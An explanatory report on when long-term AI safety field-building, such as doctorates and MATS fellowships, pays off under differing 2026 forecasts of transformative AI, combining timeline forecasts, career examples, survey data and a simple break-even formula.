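# When long-term investments in the AI safety field pay off under different AI timelines

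## What is long-horizon field-building, and how soon might transformative AI arrive?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Field-building increases the number, skill or organisation of the people who do this work. For example, training students to test whether a model deceives its users is field-building, while running those tests is direct work. Most field-building reduces the amount of research done now to increase it later, because the people who teach, supervise and raise money could often be doing research themselves.

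Some field-building aims at results within months, as short fellowships do. Long-horizon field-building is the kind whose main returns come three or more years after someone spends the money or time. It has four main forms:

- A doctorate gives one person years of supervised practice, and the graduate should then be able to choose and run safety projects alone.
- Textbooks and courses put scattered knowledge in order, which lets many students reach the edge of current research with little help from the few experts.
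- A new subfield, with its own problems, journals and reviewers, makes it possible for academics to build a career on safety questions.
- A research institute offers long-term posts and computing power for projects that outlast a grant or a student.

A student who began a doctorate in AI safety in autumn 2026 and will finish in 2031 or 2032 will be only halfway through if AI transforms the world in 2029, and the supervisor's time will have achieved little. If the transformation comes in 2045, the student will have had more than a decade as a trained researcher and may have trained others. The relevant delay is the pipeline lag, the time from a person's recruitment to their first useful independent contribution. For a doctoral student, this lag may be shorter than the degree, since some do useful independent work before they graduate.

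Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the same point about recruitment. Outreach to school and college students seems much less valuable if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 than if they do so by 2035 or 2045. But Forethought argues that some slow work suffers if it is left until the urgent work is done and there is clearly time for it. For example, a field that starts training professors in 2034 will not have experienced ones in 2035.

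### Why a timeline is a distribution

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Because this definition depends on effects, a system could outperform every human on every exam and still not count as TAI until people put it to use. AI timelines are beliefs about when TAI will arrive. Short timelines put it within about three years, medium timelines in three to ten years, and long timelines more than ten years away. Forethought bases its three scenarios on a different event, the full automation of AI research and development, which it places at the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

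When people state a timeline as a single year, that year is usually a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. A student or a funder also needs to know the chance of arrival by other dates. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated when an "automated coder" would arrive in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They define this as AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give it up. Brendan Halstead's model put the chance of arrival at 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. On those numbers, the student who finishes in 2031 or 2032 would have somewhere between a 20% and a 40% chance of graduating before the automated coder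 arrives.

The simplest of the August models also shows where the spread comes from. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a programmer's work, so that an uplift of 1 means no help at all. The model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace until it reaches the level of an automated coder:

months to arrival = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at arrival − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

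Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at arrival. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which points to late spring 2028. But he also regarded 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for today's uplift, in light of a study that found between 1.04 and 1.2. Using 1.04 in the same formula, with his other guesses unchanged, gives about 44 months, or spring 2030. Disagreement over how much AI helps programmers today can therefore move the date by about two years.

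The distribution also has a long late tail, because transformative AI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive much later. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that evidence for later arrival may make its forecasters less certain, because it spreads the remaining probability over more years. Growth in computing power and the research workforce also slows in the later years of their projections, which lengthens the tail. Most of the value of long training comes from these late-arrival scenarios.

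### The forecasts at the end of 2026

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians had been late 2029 and early 2032. Both forecasters moved their medians earlier mainly because AI systems were completing longer programming tasks sooner than the two had expected.

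The forecasts moved again in November, this time by more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. This milestone is harder than the automated coder because it requires AI researchers so capable that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030 in August, so it moved about three years earlier in three months, a large shift relative to a doctorate of five or six years.

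The largest single cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks investigating AI development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

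METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central finding. Lifland and colleagues ran several extrapolations, with results from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these start from Anthropic's data, directly or through METR, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The forecasters also published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

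Data from other companies point to slower change. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), released later in November. On a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models were improving, although its researchers valued the AI assistance highly. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. Benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, but much research can't be marked that way. Even some people who take the short forecasts seriously don't fully accept the November view. The AI commentator thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*,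 puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.

AI companies have named dates too. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) restated the company's target of an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. This is a goal rather than a probability estimate, and companies have reasons to set ambitious goals. But OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it met its previous goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). He uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human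 cognitive abilities.

Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Without that assumption, the median would be later. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, reports that the panel's definition of AGI was AI that surpasses professionals in the top tenth in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Neither forecast accounts for the November evidence.

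| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Where the student of autumn 2026 would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | First or second year |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) | Second year |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) | End of second year; end of fourth |
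| Hassabis in The Free Press Journal, October 2026 | AGI as human-level cognition | 2028 or 2029 | Second to fourth year |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Recently graduated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI by the panel's definition | Median of 2050, if before 2100 | Some 18 years into a career |

Different definitions explain part of this spread, but not the gap between 2027 and 2050. Cost aside, AI that automates all white-collar work is at least as hard to reach as the institute's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues think it may well come before 2028. The two groups also disagree about how AI will develop, in large part about whether AI that speeds up AI research will set off a rapid feedback loop, or whether computing power, money and the messiness of real work will hold it back.

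Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow, which gives some reason to discount the late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. But his comparison rests mainly on benchmarks and company revenue. Most of the same forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Because TAI is defined by effects of that kind, forecasters who badly underestimated benchmark scores could be much less wrong about when TAI will arrive.

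Another weakness of the short forecasts is that they leave out politics. Since August, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its forecasters had not settled whether their dates allowed for government intervention. A slowdown is plausible. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary one, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind support and President Trump opposes. If it happened, the student might gain years that none of these technical models include.

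### Which milestone is the deadline?

Most of the near dates in the table are for the automation of programming or AI research, and none is for TAI as defined above. Automated research should come sooner than TAI because it needs only software that works well inside a few companies, while a change on the scale of the industrial revolution also needs factories, laboratories, firms and governments to adopt the technology. So a plan to produce safety researchers "before TAI" may need to produce them before AI research is automated.

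This is because an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, as OpenAI points out. Once a company can run thousands of these, one more newly trained human adds less to the total, even if the wider economy has barely changed. Decisions about how to build and control the systems may also come early. Thezvi distinguishes several milestones, including a "point of no return" after which human choices no longer affect the outcome. That point could arrive without any visible change in daily life.

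It is unclear how much earlier this deadline falls. In his August forecast, Halstead simulated the interval between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. To allow for factors his model omits, he capped the interval at two, five or ten years in some runs, left it uncapped in others, and set a minimum of six months in a quarter of all runs. A doctoral student would have no time to adjust if the interval were six months, but with ten years could finish the degree and work for several years alongside automated researchers.

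Automation might not make trained people useless immediately, either. OpenAI aims to build a system that works under human supervision, and as long as people supervise it, they have to choose which safety questions it works on and judge whether its answers are sound. People with long training might be more valuable then than they are now. Forethought expects progress after automation to be slower if automation comes later, so this period would be longer in the futures where today's students have time to graduate.

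## How long does it take a newcomer to become a productive safety researcher?

A newcomer who can already program and wins a place on a fellowship can probably do useful independent safety research one to two years after applying. A doctorate in computer science takes nearly six years in the United States. These totals combine a few measurements with a lot of guesswork, because most of the evidence covers a single stage or a single career.

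The path has seven stages, which often overlap:

- First contact is when someone first meets a serious argument that AI could cause great harm. Judging by individual stories, people act on it anywhere from a few months to seven years later.
- The decision to switch takes a few months to two years, in which people talk to researchers and try out the work. Here too there are only individual stories.
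- Technical training takes one to four months for someone who already programs, and several years for someone who must first learn programming and mathematics. The evidence is expert advice and a few cases.
- The first supervised project lasts 10 to 12 weeks at MATS, a large fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, after a wait of two to five months for a place. Programme calendars make this the best-documented stage.
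- The first paper tends to come three to nine months after that project begins, according to a small survey. The time to a first job varies more.
- Independent research means choosing a question and getting a useful answer without a supervisor. Fast starters seem to manage this about a year after their first project begins, which is a guess from a few careers.
- The ability to mentor others may take another one to four years. This is the weakest guess of all.

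The pipeline lag here starts when someone decides to switch to safety research, so it excludes the years when they were only interested. It also excludes the time they need to become a good mentor, which matters because the field is short of mentors.

### Careers with dates

In his first week at university in 2015, Marius Hobbhahn got a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI that surpasses humans. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then took a master's degree and started a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 he began safety research alongside the doctorate, with a grant. In early 2023 he paused the doctorate to join MATS, where he concluded that deception by AI systems was the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for it. He then founded Apollo Research to test for it.

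Hobbhahn did his first safety research about seven years after he first encountered AI safety, and started an organisation about a year later. He could take that last step quickly partly because he had spent the earlier years learning machine learning. Someone without that background would probably need more than a year to take the same step.

Neel Nanda first encountered AI safety ideas at 14, through online fiction, but expected to go into finance until a careers call in his second year at Cambridge persuaded him to look into safety work. After graduating in 2020, he did three consecutive safety internships. He now thinks he achieved nothing useful in the first and not much in the second, but he learned from them that safety work was a real career. He then joined Anthropic, roughly two years after the careers call and one year after starting full-time safety work. There he found a good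 mentor and work that suited him.

Nanda, who now leads a team at Google DeepMind, also provides rare evidence of how long it takes to reach the mentoring stage. In April 2025, about four years after he joined Anthropic, he wrote in *How I Think About My Research Process* that he had supervised more than 20 papers. But he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that his quick progress was mostly luck. He entered interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, when it was tiny and about to grow, and people in such a field can quickly become among the most experienced. Newcomers in 2026 join a larger field and will probably need longer to stand out.

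Two younger researchers moved faster after their first contact with the field. Gabriel Wu received *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, when he arrived at Harvard. He joined a weekly discussion group, attended a long workshop and took an interpretability bootcamp the following winter. He then applied for an internship at the safety organisation Redwood Research for the next summer. He now works at OpenAI. His first supervised research came perhaps one to two years after he received the book, though this is uncertain because his account gives seasons but no years.

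Adam Kaufman had long thought that superintelligent AI would be frightening, but he did not expect it in his lifetime. At college he joined a Harvard AI Safety Team reading group, and he met Redwood's chief executive at a retreat. He did MATS at Redwood, took time off from his studies and has worked at Redwood since, so he had a research job before he finished his degree.

Wu and Kaufman had access to a student group, a retreat or bootcamp, and an organisation that took interns. Hobbhahn had far fewer such options in 2015, since MATS only began in the winter of 2021–22. This shortage may partly explain why the older careers took longer, so they may overstate how long a student starting today would need to become productive.

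All four are success stories collected by an employee of a foundation that funds many of these programmes. She asked people whose work she valued how they had got there, and published the answers to encourage more recruitment. She said she had partly cherry-picked them, and most of the stories are summaries that an AI model wrote and she lightly edited. They show how fast the path can be for people who succeed, but not how fast it usually is or how many people never finish it.

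Some newcomers never become productive safety researchers. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes how a would-be researcher tried for four years to enter the field, with only nine months of funding in 2019, and then left. A former MATS fellow reported applying for safety jobs "for years" and had begun to doubt that it was worthwhile. The average time taken by those who succeed leaves out such cases, even though funders pay for their training too.

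### Training and the wait for a place

Nanda advises newcomers to interpretability to spend at most a month of full-time work, about 200 hours, on the basics. He assumes they already know some Python and machine learning. He then recommends two to four weeks of small throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days, before gradually taking on longer ones. He says his fellows, who are often new to interpretability, can publish at a top conference within a few months. But they won places in a competitive programme, so their pace is a poor guide for everyone else.

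One newcomer, who commented on Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, seems to have had a slightly slower start. This person left a job and spent four months studying while working on a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for beginners. They then did two phases of MATS, followed by about a year of independent research on grants. They don't say when their research became useful to anyone else.

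AI may be shortening this stage. In a July 2025 interview, Wiblin asked Nanda whether language models let junior people catch up faster than they could four years earlier, and Nanda answered, "Oh, so much." He also had the impression that his fellows had become much better within six months, partly because better models helped them write code. This is one mentor's view, and the models have improved a great deal since.

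AI tools probably save less time on the skills that come later. A beginner finds out within minutes whether code runs, but may wait months to learn whether a research question was a good one. Nanda thinks this slow feedback is why research judgement takes so long to acquire, and recommends relying on a mentor's judgement in the meantime. A newcomer with good AI tools might therefore produce a first paper much sooner but take almost as long to become independent.

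Waiting for a training programme to start adds months in which a recruit may learn little. MATS closed applications for its summer 2025 programme on 18 April and started it on 16 June, two months later. The wait was nearly four months for autumn 2026, from 7 June to 28 September, although MATS now runs three programmes a year to expand its capacity. It is four and a half months for the next programme, for which MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives a deadline of 6 September 2026 and a start date of 19 January 2027.

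Most applicants wait longer than that because they are not accepted. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120, or roughly one in 18, received offers. No figure for the lag includes the time the others spend reapplying, studying alone or trying elsewhere.

### How soon MATS fellows publish

The best available measurement of the next stage comes from a third-quarter 2025 survey of former fellows. According to MATS, 40% and 33% of respondents from the two newest cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with 64% to 100% in the seven earlier ones. The cohort dates suggest that the newest fellows had published less because they had had less time, not because quality had declined.

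MATS numbers its intakes in order and adds ".1" for fellows who stay on for an extension, so the two newest cohorts, 8.0 and 8.1, both come from the summer 2025 intake. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, that intake had 98 fellows, who worked from June to August and presented their projects on 22 August. At the time of the survey, they were still in the programme or had only just left it, so many had not had time to publish.

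The fourth intake ran in the summer of 2023 and the seventh in the winter of 2024–25, so the earlier intakes had longer to publish. Combining each main cohort with its extension gives larger groups and a rough picture of how publications build up. The starting months for the winter intakes are approximate.

| Intake | Time from start to survey | Respondents | Published anything | Published at a top conference |
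|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 (8.0, 8.1) | Up to 3½ months | 33 | 36% | 18% |
| Winter 2024–25 (7.0, 7.1) | 6–9 months | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| Summer 2024 (6.0, 6.1) | 12–15 months | 23 | 74% | 43% |
| Winter 2023–24 (5.0, 5.1) | 18–21 months | 10 | 100% | 70% |
| Summer 2023 (4.0) | About 2 years | 10 | 70% | 30% |

If the intakes were otherwise alike, the share of respondents who had published something would reach half between about three and nine months after starting. The share is similar for the winter 2024–25 and summer 2024 intakes, so most of those who publish at all seem to do so within nine months. Papers at top conferences take longer, and even after a year fewer than half of the respondents had one. Conference deadlines and peer review probably explain some of that delay.

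An earlier survey fits this pattern. In 2024, MATS surveyed former fellows of its first four intakes. It received 72 responses, covering 46% of those fellows, and 68% of the respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme. For some, more than two years had passed since the programme. So perhaps a quarter to a third of fellows never publish. The most common publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, which usually takes less time than a conference paper. If the 2025 survey also counted such posts, its short lag is weak evidence of how soon people finish substantial research.

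The publication rate for the newest intake, more than a third for summer 2025, seems too high for so soon after the program in any case. MATS reported that almost all fellows in its spring 2024 extension had joined it because ten weeks were too short. By then they had only just built up momentum and were far from publishable results. The survey lists people under their latest cohort, so some may have published after an earlier stay, and others may have finished work they had begun elsewhere.

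That spring 2024 extension gives a more believable lag for a full project. It ran from April to July, after a ten-week winter programme. About 75% of its 36 fellows had published in some form when MATS reviewed their progress about five months later. MATS also reports that 57% had a peer-reviewed paper, but it describes this in one place as a share of all fellows and in another as a share of those who had published, which would be 43% of all fellows. Either way, roughly half had a peer-reviewed paper within a year of starting.

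Finding a job may take longer than producing a paper. At the same follow-up, 3 of the 18 people who replied had no job, and MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and succeeded. Most respondents to a survey at the end of the extension worried about technical requirements, such as the three to five years of engineering experience that top companies ask for, which a few months of research do not replace.

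The 2025 survey has other weaknesses. Its cohorts contain only 4 to 20 people. All four respondents in cohort 5.1 had published, but by a standard calculation that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 40%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two newest intakes, but it could easily explain the differences among the older ones. Former fellows who were doing well were probably also keener to reply, which would bias the results upward, while the analysis treats missing answers as "no", which would bias them downward.

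The analysis, which names no author, also shows signs of errors. It places all 18 members of cohort 8.1 at leading AI companies and 94% at safety organisations, when they were still fellows or had only just finished. Its written conclusions rank contacts and credentials above skills as benefits of the programme, but its table puts improved skills first. The publication figures may be sound, but they aren't reliable enough for plans that need accuracy to the month.

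A more basic problem with using a first paper as the end of the lag is that it shows only that someone can do research under supervision, since a fellowship mentor often suggests the question and decides when to drop it. The survey also doesn't count earlier training. Of the 72 former fellows in the 2024 survey, 60% had a master's degree or a doctorate, so the lag in a fellowship is short partly because many fellows had already trained for years at universities.

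### How long a doctorate takes

Time to a doctorate is far better documented. NCSES, the US government's centre for science statistics, tries to survey everyone who earns a research doctorate in the country. Its 2024 survey covered 58,131 people from 459 institutions. NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* reports three medians for the 1,772 graduates in computer science:

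- 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme
- 6.8 years from the start of graduate school
- 8.0 years from the bachelor's degree

Which figure a funder or adviser should use depends on how far along the student is. Someone who began a doctorate in autumn 2026 would, at the median, finish around the middle of 2032. A student who has just completed a bachelor's degree and follows the typical path would finish in 2034. The 8.0 years between the two degrees include master's degrees, jobs and breaks before the doctorate, and some of that time may build useful skills.

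The median computer science doctorate takes 5.7 years, the same as the median for all fields together in NCSES's *Median years to science and engineering research doctorate*. The median is 5.3 years in mathematics and in engineering and 6.0 in the social sciences, so a field-builder could save only a few months by recruiting doctoral students from another discipline.

These medians leave out students who dropped out. They may also run slightly low because, in a growing subject, each year's quick finishers come from more recent and larger intakes than its slow finishers. On the other hand, most of the 2024 graduates were studying during the pandemic, which may have delayed some of them.

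In Britain and much of Europe, doctoral funding normally lasts three to four years, and many students take a separate master's degree first. Students often submit after their funding ends, so the doctorate itself can take longer. Even so, a European doctorate that began in autumn 2026 could end in 2030, about two years before a typical American one that began at the same time.

No official figure seems to exist for when doctoral students first do useful work on their own, which may be well before they graduate. People who model the value of student programmes have guessed that a doctoral student is about half as productive midway through the degree as at the peak of a career. They also valued an hour of a doctoral student's research at a tenth of an hour of a professional research scientist's. They called most of their assumptions first-pass guesses. The second guess matters more, because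 if it is right, a student who publishes early still adds little to the field's output until after graduation.

### The lag by route

On MATS's current calendar, someone who applied in September 2026 and won a place would start in January 2027 and, if the survey's pattern holds, would most likely publish something between April and October. MATS now expects about 75% of fellows to stay for an extension of 6 to 12 months, compared with about four months in 2024. Those who stay would finish between October 2027 and April 2028, roughly 13 to 19 months after the application deadline. It seems reasonable to expect the stronger fellows to make their first useful independent contribution around then, and the rest to do so later or never.

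If a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, many of these fellows will still be in supervised training. If the first general AI system arrives in late 2032, which was the Metaculus forecast in July, they will have had about four and a half to five years of independent work, while the typical American doctoral student who started in autumn 2026 will have graduated only a few months earlier.

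Each time in the table runs from a fellowship application, joining a student group, or the start of full-time study or a doctorate. The times for independent work assume that the person succeeds, and they exclude time lost to failed applications.

| Route | First public result | First useful independent work | What is measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer or machine learning graduate, through MATS | 7–14 months | 1–2 years (guess) | The wait and programme length come from calendars; time to publication comes from a small opt-in survey |
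| Undergraduate, through a student group and then a fellowship | 1–3 years (guess) | 2–4 years (guess) | Nothing; the ranges draw on Wu and Kaufman |
| Self-study, then short programmes and grants | 6–18 months (guess) | 1–3 years (guess) | Nothing; the ranges draw on individual accounts |
| US doctorate in computer science | 1–3 years (guess) | 2–6 years (guess) | Median time to the degree: 5.7 years |
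| British or other European doctorate | 1–3 years (guess) | 2–4 years (guess) | Nothing; three to four years is the normal period of funding |

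## How much does long training lose when the arrival date is uncertain?

If the median time to TAI is ten years, a five-year doctorate has to make someone about 1.4 times as productive as a half-year fellowship would to make up for the longer training. If the median is three years, the figure is 2.8. Both figures come from a simple formula and rise a lot if the field is growing fast or if late arrival is very unlikely.

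### The cost of a delay

Suppose someone trains for L years and then produces q units of useful research a year until TAI arrives, after which their work counts for nothing. Let S(t) be the chance that TAI has not arrived t years from now. The expected value of the training is the output of every later year, multiplied by the chance that TAI has not arrived by then:

value = q × [S(L + 1) + S(L + 2) + S(L + 3) + …]

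The simplest assumption is that the chance of arrival is the same every year. If that yearly rate is k, then S(t) = exp(−kt), and treating time as continuous turns the sum into:

value = q × exp(−kL) / k

Here exp(−kL) is the chance of finishing training of length L before TAI arrives, and those who finish work for an average of 1/k years before it does. If k is about 7% a year, the median time until TAI arrives is ten years, and those who finish training work for an average of 14 years. A fellow then has a 97% chance of finishing in time, and a doctoral student has a 71% chance.

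The doctorate breaks even if its graduates are productive enough to make up for that difference. Since the two lags differ by 4.5 years, the required advantage is exp(4.5k), which is the same as:

2^(4.5 / median years to TAI)

For a doctorate to be worthwhile, it must multiply someone's productivity by more than about 2.8 if the median arrival date is three years away, 1.4 if it is ten years away and 1.2 if it is twenty. A doctorate that doubles someone's productivity is the better choice if the median is more than 4.5 years away.

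These figures assume that students produce nothing until they graduate. If they produce half a researcher's output from the seventh month on, the requirement falls to about 1.9 with a three-year median and 1.2 with a ten-year median. If they produce a tenth, which was the guess used in the model of student programmes, the requirement is 2.6 with a three-year median and 1.3 with a ten-year median.

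Real delays are longer than five years. The median American doctorate in computer science takes 5.7 years, and nearly a year passes between applying and starting, according to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*. Assuming nine months for that wait and four and a half months for the wait before a fellowship, the two lags differ by about 5.6 years. If students produce nothing, the required advantage is then 3.6 at a three-year median and 1.5 at a ten-year median.

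The formula also assumes the fellow's output stays constant, but the fellow would learn a good deal in five years of research. So the doctoral graduate has to be 1.4 times as productive as a former fellow with several years of experience, which is harder than outperforming someone who has just finished a fellowship.

### When the yearly chance is not constant

If the chance of arrival is constant and the median is ten years, there is a one in eight chance that TAI takes more than 30 years. Even so, with the same median, ending everyone's career after 40 years raises the requirement only from 1.37 to 1.40.

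A distribution with no tail makes far more difference. Suppose TAI is certain to arrive between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030, with every date equally likely. A five-year doctorate that starts now finishes too late, and no gain in productivity can compensate. With a 5% chance that TAI instead follows the constant-chance model with a ten-year median, the doctorate breaks even if it makes someone 4.2 times as productive. With a 20% chance, it only has to make them 2.0 times as productive, although TAI is still more likely than not to arrive before mid-2029.

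So someone who expects TAI in 2028 needs to consider how much probability they put on the 2030s and beyond. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the example of Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. The forecast peaked in 2028, but he put only a 27% chance on arrival by then, and at least 10% on arrival after 2050. Those were his figures in March, before the evidence that shifted other forecasts to earlier dates in November.

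Ord's median for TAI is 2038, and he puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five. He concludes that a five-year project, such as a book, keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. That is correct for a project that delivers all its benefit on completion. The value of training for a career also depends on the number of working years after graduation, so the same calculation is exact only if the chance of arrival is constant over time. If TAI were equally likely to arrive at any time in the next six years, a student would have a 17% chance of finishing a five-year doctorate in time, but the doctorate would keep only 3% of its value, because TAI would arrive within a year of graduation.

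### Does the choice of a PhD depend on timelines?

*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) is the best-known argument that long training can be worthwhile even if AGI may arrive soon. Lawsen, a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, objected to people treating a median forecast as a deadline. At the time, a Metaculus forecast for AGI had a median of July 2027, which seemed to rule out a six-year doctorate. But the same forecast gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, and a 9% chance that it already had. Given the 91% chance that AGI had not yet arrived, a six-year delay would keep 41/91, or 45%, of a career's expected value, and would be worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled the person's impact.

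Lawsen also thought such forecasts were too unreliable to take literally. Greater uncertainty spreads the probability over a wider range of dates, which gives more weight to late arrival, though Lawsen acknowledged that it can do the same for very early arrival.

Lawsen also argues that personal fit matters more. Doctorates vary greatly in how much supervision, support and freedom they offer, and students vary in how well they cope with those conditions. Lawsen considers a doctorate closer to a junior research job than to more years of school, and mentions a student who published a notable paper in his second year. But Lawsen wrote the post quickly and offered no data on how much fit matters, so the claim about fit rests on an adviser's experience.

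The formula supports Lawsen's view when TAI is probably far away. Moving the median from twenty years to ten raises the required advantage from 1.2 to 1.4, and a supervisor's quality could easily matter more. Moving it from ten years to three doubles the required advantage, which is much harder for personal fit to outweigh. Several of the 2026 forecasts fall in that range, at least for the automation of AI research.

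Tristan Cook, one of two critics who replied to Lawsen's post, argued that it had not established the claim in its title. He reasoned that when timelines shorten, the best number of people doing doctorates probably falls, so a student should need to be a better fit than before to justify doing one. Lawsen answered that it usually makes little sense to decide centrally how many people should take each path. But Cook's point doesn't depend on central planning, because each student can apply a higher bar to their own decision.

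Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made the more damaging objection that Lawsen had counted a year of work as equally valuable whenever it happens before AGI. Todd thought the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and might still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived. In a growing field, one more person matters less each year, so he estimated that doing a year of community-building one year sooner makes it 10–20% more valuable. He expected something similar for research, because some of it has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year can't achieve as much as ten people working for ten years.

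Adding Todd's range to the formula gives the last two columns below. Each figure shows how many times as productive someone must be after a doctorate as after a half-year fellowship.

| Median time to TAI | No output during the doctorate | Half a researcher's output | No output, and work a year sooner is worth 10% more | No output, and work a year sooner is worth 20% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.8 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
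| 10 years | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 20 years | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

When the median forecast for TAI is ten or twenty years away, the growth of the field reduces the value of the doctorate more than the risk of TAI arriving first does. Ord agrees that this can happen. If Todd is right, a student who expects long timelines still has a strong reason to start useful work soon.

Lawsen replied that other omitted factors favour later work. Researchers working just before AGI will know much more about what it will look like, and research after AGI probably has some value. Experienced research leads may also become more useful as the field grows, if most new arrivals are juniors who need direction. Gleave (2024) argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that a doctorate is usually the best way to become a research lead. Todd conceded that work might become more valuable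 closer to AGI. If its value rose by 5% a year instead of falling, the requirement would be only 2.3 with a three-year median and 1.1 with a ten-year median.

Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs by type of work. A technique for testing today's models may become more useful once researchers can try it on the systems that matter. Advocates need to persuade a government early to set up a safety agency, because the agency will need years to hire staff and gain authority.

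Students can also leave before finishing. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* is by someone who quit a German doctorate in AI safety. Before starting, they had decided to reassess it later and leave if it wasn't working. A student with such a plan loses less than the formula implies if new evidence points to early arrival. For example, someone who began in autumn 2026 could respond to the November forecasts after a few months. But Lawsen noted that sometimes the evidence that timelines are short is the arrival of AGI itself, when it is too late to switch. News that timelines are longer always leaves time to act, which is a reason to begin with plans that suit short ones.

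### Planning for the timeline with the highest expected impact

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* proposes a more systematic way to choose. "Argmax" means the option with the highest value. The researcher estimates the probability of AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042, the best plan for each date, and how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. They then multiply each plan's impact by the probability of its date and follow the plan with the highest result. The author had noticed newcomers rushing into short-timeline projects without the skills to contribute much, and thought many of them would do more good by preparing for a later date.

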